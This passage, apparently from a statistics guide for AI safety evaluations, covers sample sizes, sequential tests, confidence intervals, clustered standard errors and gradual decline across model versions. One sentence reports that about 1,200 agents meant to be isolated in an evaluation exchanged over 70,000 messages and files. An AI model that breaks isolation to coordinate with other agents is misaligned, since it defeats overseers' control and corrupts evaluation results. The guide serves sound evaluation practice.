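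Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract does not name the evaluations. Small samples can easily cause this problem. For example, 40 runs with no dangerous outcomes show only that the rate is below about 7%, so they cannot support a claim that it is below 1%.

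The guarantee depends on independent runs, which evaluations often lack. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 30 items ten times, and the model gets the same result on an item every time. If all 300 runs finish without a failure, they are only as informative as 30 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate for the wider population of items is 9.5% rather than 1%.

As with a margin, failing to show that a model is below the threshold does not show that the model exceeds it. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing healthcare decision-support systems before deployment, therefore gives an "inconclusive" verdict when the confidence interval includes the threshold.

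### Stopping early with a sequential test

A fixed plan wastes runs when the answer is already clear. Dodge and Romig introduced the first known test that used earlier results to decide whether to continue, according to *Most Powerful Test Sequences with Early Stopping Options* (2021), and Abraham Wald later developed the more general sequential probability ratio test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt Wald's test to dangerous capabilities. With a threshold of 1%, it can work like this:

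1. The evaluator chooses a second, lower rate at which the model should usually pass, say 0.1%, and sets the error rates, say 5% for false clearance and 20% for false alarms.
2. A running ratio starts at 1. After each run, the evaluator multiplies it by the probability of that result at a rate of 0.1%, divided by its probability at 1%. A clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
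3. If the ratio reaches (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16, the evaluator stops and clears the model. If it falls to 0.20/(1 − 0.05) = 0.21, the evaluator stops without clearing it. Between those limits, the evaluator makes another run.

Here, the model is cleared after 307 runs with no successes. If a success occurs in the first 83 runs, the test ends and the model is not cleared. A later success adds about 254 clean runs to the number needed to clear it. On average, the test takes about 140 runs if the true rate is 1% and about 330 if it is 0.1%, compared with 473 for the fixed plan that allows one success.

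Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a saving of up to 40% on average when the model lacks the capability. In this example, a model that never succeeds needs 307 runs instead of 473, or 35% fewer. But no sequential test can clear a model after fewer than 299 runs without a success at these error rates, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail that many times in a row more than 5% of the time. The sequential test saves runs because it does not have to allow in advance for successes that never occur, so it would save nothing compared with a planned test of 299 runs.

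Wald's limits are also approximate. The procedure above wrongly clears a model with a true rate of exactly 1% about 5.5% of the time. Raising the upper limit from 16 to 20 keeps this error rate to at most 5%, but raises the number of clean runs required to 332. The test has no maximum length. At a true rate of 0.1%, it takes at least 562 runs about 16% of the time, so an evaluator with a fixed budget needs a stopping rule and has to include it when calculating the error rates. A simpler option is to keep the fixed plan and stop once the count of successes passes the permitted number, as *Optimal Sequential Procedure for Early Detection of Multiple Side Effects* (2024) does for vaccine trials.

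### Several capabilities at once

Testing many capabilities makes at least one false positive more likely. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with 20 independent outcomes and no real effects. Testing each outcome at the 5% level gave at least one false positive in 64% of studies. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, cut this to 4.7%.

For clean records, the correction requires surprisingly few extra runs, because the required number depends on the logarithm of the error rate. Clearing ten capabilities at an error rate of 0.5% each takes 528 clean runs per capability, compared with 299 for one capability at 5%.

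Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on the Simes test. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the joint null hypothesis, that every capability is at or above its threshold, if the k-th smallest is at most k × 5%/m for at least one k. Rejection shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold. Showing that a particular capability is below takes a further procedure, such as Hommel's, which builds on the Simes test. The Holm correction used in *RISED* is simpler. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. In the product experiments studied in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), 23% of changes passed under Bonferroni. About 4.5 percentage points more passed under Holm and Hommel, but only when the correction covered just the metrics meant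 to improve.

No correction is needed if a developer releases a model only when it passes all ten tests, because a model with one unacceptable capability would still have to pass the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction matters when the developer makes ten separate claims and wants all of them to be true.

### Comparing two low rates

Suppose the predecessor gives a harmful answer 0.4% of the time and the new model 0.9%. The rate has more than doubled, but the difference is only half a point. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the earlier formula gives

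n = 2.80² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,050

independent responses per model, or about 8,100 in total. At that size, the evaluator expects about 16 harmful answers from the predecessor and 36 from the new model. Pairing helps if the same prompts cause trouble for both. In the best case, where every prompt that elicits harm from the predecessor also elicits it from the new model, about 1,560 prompts are enough.

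When an evaluator tests each model against a 1% threshold, the number of responses needed depends on how far that model's rate is below the threshold, not on the difference between the two models. With about 1,180 responses, the evaluator has an 80% chance of showing that the predecessor is below 1%. The same chance for the new model requires about 59,000 responses, because its rate of 0.9% is so close to the threshold.

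A threshold test is better when the decision depends on an absolute level of danger. If a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes a certain attack more than 1% of the time, the predecessor's rate doesn't affect whether the new model needs them.

Danger thresholds are hard to set in units that an evaluation can measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract, and that evaluators have to use proxies. For example, they can test whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, since they cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with its help. It is hard to say what exam score would correspond to an intolerable risk. A forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complains that developers usually do not explain why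 their models' results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

Comparison with a predecessor is more useful when no such threshold exists and people already have reason to accept the earlier model. It also cancels some measurement errors. If an automated grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, nobody can use it to show that either model's rate of harmful answers is below 1%, even if both rates are 0.1%. But the false positives raise both scores by about the same amount, so the difference between them remains nearly correct. That advantage disappears if the new model's style makes the grader err more often.

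### Intervals for small samples

The confidence intervals in earlier sections rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this approximation holds with few items. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They then calculated how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

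With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with smaller datasets they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Both kinds have zero width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Bowyer and colleagues show this on real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions, where some normal intervals also extend below 0% or above 100%.

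The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, but safety evaluators often work with rates near zero. At a true rate of 1%, coverage calculated from the binomial distribution is only 63% with 100 items and 80% with 300. Almost all the failures are intervals that lie too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. Even with 1,000 items, coverage is 93%.

The alternatives are easy to calculate. For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate that the data do not reject, using the standard error implied by the candidate instead of the observed rate. With observed rate p̂ and z = 1.96, it is

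[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 0 successes in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval extends from 0 to 16%. The Bayesian method starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on k successes in n runs to obtain a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The middle 95% of this distribution is the Bayesian interval, which also has an upper end of 16% for the same data. To compare two models, the evaluator draws thousands of values from each model's distribution and subtracts one model's values from the other's in pairs.

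The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, since the true rates came from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues checked this by generating data from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. In a safety evaluation, an interval that is too wide usually does less harm than one that is too narrow.

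A better method does not make a very small comparison reliable. Suppose the predecessor succeeds on 0 of 20 items and the new model on 4 of another 20. The normal interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 38 points, which excludes zero. The Bayesian calculation gives a 97.6% probability that the new model's rate is higher, so its 95% interval barely excludes zero. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives a p-value of 0.11, which is not significant. Fisher's test is conservative, and *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) reports power gains of up to around 15% over it in some settings. With 20 items per model, the verdict can depend on the method, so evaluators should choose the method before seeing the data.

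Miller defends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works with thousands of items, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They still argue that evaluators cannot easily know in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives perform no worse on large samples. This argument is persuasive for rare outcomes because the expected number of successes matters more than the number of items, and 1,000 items at a rate of 0.1% yield only one success on average. Miller's advice to use at least 1,000 questions assumes scores spread across the whole range.

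### Floors and ceilings

If two models both have a true success rate of 0% on a set of tasks, more runs will only produce more zeros, even if one model fails at the first step of every attack and the other at the last. Likewise, if a model scores 100%, a much more capable successor cannot score higher. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, according to Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities*.

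The non-inferiority formula is dangerously lenient when both models score 0% or both score 100%. The observed difference and the estimated standard error are then both zero, so the new model passes with any margin, even after five items. An exact calculation removes this false precision. If the models never disagree on n independent items, the 95% upper bound on the share of items where the new model does worse is about 3/n, so showing non-inferiority within a 4-point margin takes 74 items. The conclusion still applies only to items of similar difficulty to those tested.

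Floors and ceilings matter less for a threshold test than for a comparison between models. Zero successes in many trials still shows that the success rate on these tasks is below the threshold, and a perfect score can show that it is above. To compare two models, the evaluator needs tasks of intermediate difficulty, or a score that counts completed steps. Before testing the new model, the evaluator can run the predecessor and replace tasks that it always fails or always completes. The evaluator should keep some of the hardest tasks, because a new model may be the first to complete them.

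## Why runs are not independent evidence, and how to correct for it

Most of the sample sizes above assume that each run adds new information. In real evaluations, runs often share something that pushes their results in the same direction. This dependence has several sources:

- Repeated runs of one item. A model that has refused a request nine times will probably refuse it a tenth time, so the tenth run adds little.
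- Items in a family. Ten attacks on the same simulated network may all depend on whether the model can get past one login page.
- Paraphrases and translations. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, asks each question in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in English will often fail in French too.
- A shared automated grader. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines language models that each rated the same answers ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an answer once tended to misjudge it again.
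- A shared server or session. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, repeated a set of reasoning tests with the models' deliberate randomness switched off. The scores still varied between runs, which they attribute to the servers and processors. A fault on one afternoon can affect every run made that afternoon.
- One training run standing for a whole version. If the developer repeated the training with a different random seed, the rate of harmful answers might change, but all of the evaluator's results come from a single set of weights.
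- Agents that influence one another. In one OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that investigated the case with Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, found that these supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

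### The design effect

Suppose that n items fall into families of m items each. Every result has variance σ², two results from the same family have correlation ρ, and results from different families are independent. The sum of the results in one family then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

variance of a family's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

There are n/m families, so the variance of the grand total is nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

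variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without the bracketed term, this is the usual formula for independent items. The bracketed term is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. The standard error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

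The correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between families. Items count as independent if ρ is 0, while a whole family counts as one item if ρ is 1, because all its items give the same result. Kaur calculates that with ρ = 0.1, families of 10 give a design effect of 1.9 and families of 25 give 3.4. If the 200 harmful requests in the earlier example came from 20 templates with 10 requests each and ρ were 0.1, they would give as much information as 105 independent requests. The standard error of the difference would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 points, and the minimum detectable difference from about 9 to 12.5 points.

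The effect of correlation varies widely between evaluations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of recommendations for industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, so the design effect was about 40 and the whole test was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. On Arena, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation made almost no difference there, because voters rarely reuse a prompt.

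Kaur warns that substituting the effective sample size into a binomial calculation is only a rough approximation. The error can be large when a model has given no harmful answers. Suppose a model gives none on 300 prompts from 12 families of 25, with ρ = 0.1. If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate would be 1%. Using the effective sample size of 88 gives a bound of 3.3%. Kaur recommends instead a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate drawn from a common distribution. With the same ρ, this model gives a bound of 2.0%.

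### Standard errors from the families themselves

An evaluator needs a value of ρ to plan a test, but not to analyse one. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which uses the observed correlations directly. Let s_ic be the score on item i in family c, and s̄ the average over all n items. Then

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum covers every pair of different items within each family. If items in a family tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In practice, the evaluator can subtract the overall average from every score, add up the results within each family, square each family's total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by n. This gives the same answer, apart from a negligible difference in how the ordinary standard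 error treats small samples.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage. The last two columns below follow from his ratios.

| Test | Questions | Families | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Design effect | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
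| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of the effective sample size. An evaluator who treated questions about the same passage as independent would report an interval for DROP a third as wide as it should be.

The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a family, and the choice can change the conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares several groupings on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, for nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks. When the questions were treated as independent, the test was too small to separate the models in four pairs. It was too small for five pairs when each subject was split in half to make 28 families, and for all nine when the questions were grouped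 into four levels of difficulty. The median ρ in the last grouping was only 0.019, but with about 3,000 questions per family, that gives a design effect of nearly 60.

Grouping by difficulty seems wrong here, because any new set of questions would again include all four levels. Groups should count as families if another evaluator writing a new version of the test would probably end up with different ones. Reading passages, attack templates and simulated networks usually qualify, but a fixed list of subjects or risk areas that every version must cover does not.

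### Pairing removes shared difficulty

When both models attempt the same items, much of the variation between items affects both of them. Write the score of model A on item i as

s_Ai = μ_A + h_i + u_Ai + e_Ai

where μ_A is A's average, h_i is how much easier or harder the item is for both models, u_Ai is how much easier or harder it is for A in particular, and e_Ai is luck in that run. Subtracting B's score on the same item removes h_i. The model-specific part and the luck remain, so pairing helps most when two models find the same items hard, as successive versions of a model often do.

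In Miller's notation, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x is a model's average score on an item over infinitely many runs. His estimate of 969 items comes from an example in which pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, which appears to be a slip. Each model's variance in the example is 1/12 and the correlation is 0.5, so the covariance is 1/24 and the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, half the unpaired variance. With that figure, the test needs 727 items.

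Pairing and clustering work together. If d_ic is the new model's score minus the predecessor's on item i in family c, and d̄ is the average difference, Miller's paired clustered standard error is

paired clustered SE = (1/n) × √[Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄)]

The evaluator follows the same steps as before, using differences instead of scores. If a family is equally hard for both models, that difficulty cancels. Differences within a family are still correlated when the new model has changed more on some families than on others.

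In the example with 200 requests, suppose the new model complies with 12 requests that the predecessor refused, and refuses 4 that the predecessor complied with. The difference is still +4 points, and the paired standard error is 2.0 points if the items are independent. But suppose the requests come from 20 templates, with 10 requests each. If the 16 changes fall in 16 different templates, the paired clustered standard error is 1.8 points. If the 12 new compliances come from just two templates, six from each, and the other four changes come from four other templates, the clustered standard error is 4.3 points. In that case, the evaluator has good evidence that two templates now work better against the model, but little evidence about templates in general.

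### More runs, more items or more families

Miller splits the variance of a model's average score into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from luck in the runs. With n independent items and K runs of each, it is

variance = [Var(x) + E(σ_i²)/K] / n

Here Var(x) is the variance between items and E(σ_i²) is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs per item shrink only the second part, while more items shrink both.

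In Miller's example, outcomes are yes-or-no and success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The variance between items is 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same item is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. Adding runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. For a fixed total of 1,000 runs, giving each of 250 items four runs produces twice the variance of giving each of 1,000 items one run.

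When an item has several runs, the evaluator should average them and calculate the standard error from the item averages. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), a study of how consistently AI agents perform, follows this practice because pooling all the runs would treat repeated runs of the same item as independent.

Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing removes some of the variance between items but none of the random variation between runs. In Miller's example, where the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, running each model four times per item instead of once cuts the variance of the difference by 60%. With 198 items and the corrected variance, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 5.7.

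Tests with the same average score can need different remedies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a regression model to separate variance between runs from variance between items. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tests on which a set of models scored about 83%. One has word problems about small tables, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less from run to run but more from one problem to another. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic test, and extra items would help more on the table problems.

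With families, there are three parts. For G families of m items with K runs each,

variance = F/G + I/(G × m) + R/(G × m × K)

where F is the variance between families, I the variance between items in a family and R the variance between runs. The number of families divides all three. The table below uses invented but plausible values for a paired difference, F = 0.008, I = 0.032 and R = 0.040, which correspond to ρ = 0.1 with one run per item.

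| Families | Items per family | Runs per item for each model | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | unlimited | 1 | 2.0 |

The three designs in the middle rows all use twice as many runs as the first, but doubling the number of families helps most. It helps even more than writing unlimited new items for the original 20 families. A new family usually costs more than a new paraphrase, and much more than another run, so the cheapest plan depends on these costs as well as on the variances.

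Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found that variety had a similar benefit in real leaderboards. They used a reliability coefficient that runs from 0, when a ranking is all noise, to 1, when it would stay the same under new test conditions. They projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings across diverse tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75.

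The best way to divide a fixed number of responses between more items and more responses per item can depend on the metric. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings, using distributions fitted to data on toxic and offensive posts. Their main measure was the distance between a model's average rating of an item and the average human rating. Noise in either average distorts that distance, and they often got stronger evidence from fewer items with more responses each, up to 100 per item. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer to the human ratings, more items were better. A rate of unwanted outcomes is a plain average, so Miller's analysis applies to it despite their main result. An evaluator who scores models by their distance from human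 judgments of harm may need many more responses per item.

### These items, or items like them

Whether the variance between items matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). The same distinction applies to rates of harmful answers.

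If only these exact questions matter, their selection adds no uncertainty. The variance of the score is then E(σ_i²)/(nK), and more runs can reduce it almost to zero. In Miller's example, with 200 items and ten runs of each, the standard error is 0.9 points for the fixed set and 2.2 points for the wider population. With one run per item, the evaluator can't calculate the fixed-set standard error from the data, because estimating the variance between runs requires at least two runs of some items.

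A fixed set is the right target when the evaluator cares about those particular items. For example, a developer that has patched 200 known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) may want to check that the new model still resists all of them. The evaluator then does not need to cluster by template, though a shared grader or server could still make the results dependent. A fixed set also suits checking whether a software update has changed the scores.

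Most safety claims concern prompts and attacks that nobody has written yet, so the analysis must generalize to the wider population of items. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could find strong evidence that a new model is worse on these 200 requests but not that it is worse on similar ones. It is more dangerous to clear a new model using a narrow interval that applies only to the fixed items and then claim that it is no worse in general use, because the chance of false clearance may be far above 5%.

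The wider population is also partly hypothetical, because evaluators rarely choose items at random. If they wrote only the attacks they could think of, a correct interval for generalized accuracy applies to attacks that similar people would think of. Keller and colleagues' generalized linear mixed model estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model, which can give narrower intervals than simple averages. It needs more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check, but it can't make up for types of attack missing from the test.

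### Three runs or 5,000 puzzles

The unit of analysis is whatever the evaluator counts as one observation. Guo and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. They gave language models 5,000 puzzles about rearranging lists, under several conditions, and ran each condition three times. With a prompt that encouraged longer reasoning, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points for the four models whose tests they report in detail. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 points supported the claim that the prompt made no important difference.

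The test used three observations per condition, each the average score of one run. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness. They do not regard the runs as independent samples from a population, because the runs used the same puzzles with deliberate randomness switched off. The spread between runs therefore does not show how the result would change with new puzzles.

Using run averages as the observations also inflated their effect sizes. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the observations. On the harder puzzles, GPT-4o solved 28% by reasoning alone and 90% with access to a solver program. Because the run averages differed from each other by only a point or two, d was above 30 for this comparison in every model, and Guo and colleagues warn readers not to interpret it as a conventional effect size.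 With individual puzzles as the observations, d for GPT-4o would be about 1.6, which is still very large but believable.

Guo and colleagues say that a paired test on the 5,000 puzzles would have been stronger and needed no extra model calls, but they could not run one because they had not linked each puzzle's results across conditions. They call their equivalence claim suggestive until someone does such a test. Evaluators can avoid this problem with little effort by recording the item, family, run and session for every result.

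However, a test on individual puzzles could miss effects of the session. GPT-4o's average without the solver had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. Even if only 2,000 of the puzzles counted as hard, independent chance variation on each puzzle would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1 point. Three runs are too few to be sure, but something shared, such as the state of the server, may have moved many answers together. If an evaluator tests the predecessor in one session and the new model in another, such a shift looks like a difference between the models. Alternating the two models within each of several sessions cancels much of the shift.

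### What clustering cannot fix

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few families, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes in a discussion of tests built from 2 to 10 sources. For G equal-sized families, the simple correction is to multiply the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)) and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.09 for 20 families, 2.78 for 5 and 12.7 for 2. In the example where two templates supplied all the new compliances, the interval grows from 4 ± 8.4 to 4 ± 9.2 points. More elaborate corrections exist, but they are also limited by the number of families observed.

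With a single family, Miller's formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because deviations from the average always add up to zero. But the data contain no information about how results vary between families. Even if the evaluator knew ρ from elsewhere, adding items could never raise the family's effective sample size above 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, it takes 81 items to match 9 independent ones, and no number of items can match 10. Repeated ratings by an automated grader have the same limit. In the VerifyBench tests of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings of an answer by the most independent grader were equivalent to 1.81 independent ratings, and adding more could never raise that above 1.99.

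Estimating ρ from a small pilot is risky too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* cites simulations from medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate ρ well enough for planning. An evaluator without good earlier data should calculate the sample size for several values of ρ.

A single training run per version creates a similar problem when a developer wants to know whether a new training method makes models more dangerous. Answering that question takes several training runs of each method. Suppose that the harm rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs that differ only in random seed. With one training run per method, the standard error of the difference between the methods is then at least 2.8 points (2 × √2), however many items the evaluator uses. This problem doesn't affect a decision about whether to release a particular model, because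 that decision concerns only that set of weights.

Hardy and colleagues measured an analogous limit for scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. Most of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset had only two or three scaffolds. Their formula for the reliability of a ranking with unlimited tasks is

reliability = (variance between models) / (variance between models + model–scaffold variance / number of scaffolds)

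where the model–scaffold variance reflects how much better some models do with particular scaffolds. With the scaffolds available, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. A scaffold that is equally awkward for both models cancels from a comparison. One that developers tuned for the predecessor does not, and it can make a more capable new model look safer than it is.

Communication between agents is harder still to correct for, because a method that one agent discovers can change the results of hundreds of others. Evaluators then can't group the runs into independent families, since any agent may have influenced any other. They have to isolate the agents and check the logs for contact between them. If isolation fails, the whole evaluation is closer to one observation than to 1,200, and evaluators would have to repeat all of it several times, with no contact between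 repetitions, to measure its variability.

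## Testing version after version: cumulative worsening and repeated tests

A non-inferiority test limits how much worse one version may be than another, but small declines can add up over successive releases. If each version's rate of complying with harmful requests may be up to 2 percentage points higher than the last version's, ten approvals could raise that rate from 10% to 30%, even if the result of every comparison was correct.

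Adding items doesn't solve this, because a model that is worse by slightly less than the margin can still pass a very precise test. Shrinking the margin does, but it requires many more items. To keep the total worsening over ten versions within 4 points, an evaluator who tests each version only against the one before it needs a margin of 0.4 points. That margin requires about 69,600 items per model, under the same assumptions that gave 696 for a margin of 4 points.

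### Gradual decline in medical software

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in diagnostic software that learns from data. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software without a new review if they followed a procedure agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated several automatic procedures.

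Their outcomes were sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), so higher is better. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared six policies:

- **Fixed** keeps the original version forever.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** tests each update against the latest approved version, at a 5% significance level.
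- **Baseline** tests each update against the original version, also at 5%.
- **BAC** (bad approval count) tests each update against every version approved so far. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any of them. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 time points to at most 0.2.
- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) makes the same comparisons but allows more errors after an update has proved clearly better than earlier ones.

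In the simulation of gradual decline, the manufacturer proposed updates over 200 time points. Each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of worsening and ten of improvement. In a third, each proposed model was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions, and its version counts include the original.

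| Policy | Gradual decline: versions approved | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | – | – | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

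Under Reset, sensitivity fell by 7 points, and specificity fell by about as much. The individual tests were correct, since each update really was acceptable compared with the version before it. But two such updates in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points, so the second is plainly worse than the version two steps back. BAC also compares each update with that earlier version, and on average it approved only about one update before the decline stopped.

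The Baseline policy also stopped the gradual decline but did badly when models improved and then got worse. The original version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so the policy kept approving models that were better than the original but worse than the current version. It approved 43 versions on average and lost much of the earlier improvement.

The protection prevents some approvals and delays others. When every proposal was a large improvement, BAC approved 3.0 updates on average, compared with 3.4 under Reset and 18 under Blind. In the paper's table, all three policies ended with a sensitivity near 80%, although the text gives a final gap of 4 points between BABR and Reset. The main drawback was that patients spent longer with an inferior version. In a fourth simulation, where the manufacturer retrained the same kind of model on accumulating data, BAC approved 2.2 updates and Reset approved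 3.5. Average sensitivity was 82.5% under BAC and 84.0% under Reset.

Feng and colleagues studied only simulated diagnostic accuracy, not the safety outcomes that AI evaluators measure. BAC also failed when the ranking of the models changed over time, ending with a sensitivity of 63% when keeping the original version would have given 77%. A safety evaluator could have the same problem if attackers change their methods and the version that best resisted last year's jailbreaks is weak against this year's.

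In the decline simulation, the requirement to improve on at least one measure provided most of the protection against decline. A non-inferiority test on a single harm rate has no such requirement, so testing each new version against all earlier ones would still permit its harm rate to rise one margin above the best of them. But this limit does not grow as more versions follow.

BAC doesn't need a stricter significance level for the extra comparisons, because an update has to pass all of them. The comparisons start with the oldest approved version and stop at the first failure. Having to pass every comparison lowers power. Suppose a new model and ten earlier versions all have the same true rate, and the evaluator tests each on a separate sample of 696 items with a margin of 4 points. The new model passes any one comparison 80% of the time but passes all ten less than 40% of the time. Raising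 the chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about 1,300 items per model.

### Choosing the reference version

The last version is the natural reference for a release decision because people use it now. Pairing also helps this comparison the most, but the comparison can miss a slow decline across several versions.

Comparing each new version with a fixed early version limits the total worsening and takes fewer test items than using a tiny margin at every step. If each version is 0.4 points worse than the last, the fifth new version is 2 points worse than the reference. Showing that this is within a 4-point margin takes 2,783 items, compared with 69,600 for the tiny margin. However, this method allows a developer to lose improvements made after the reference version. For example, if the rate of compliance with harmful requests falls from 10% to 4% and then rises to 9%, the latest model is 1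 point better than the first version but 5 points worse than the one it replaces.

An absolute threshold stops any worsening that crosses it, however slow, but allows any that stays below it. With a threshold of 20%, a rise from 4% to 19% would pass.

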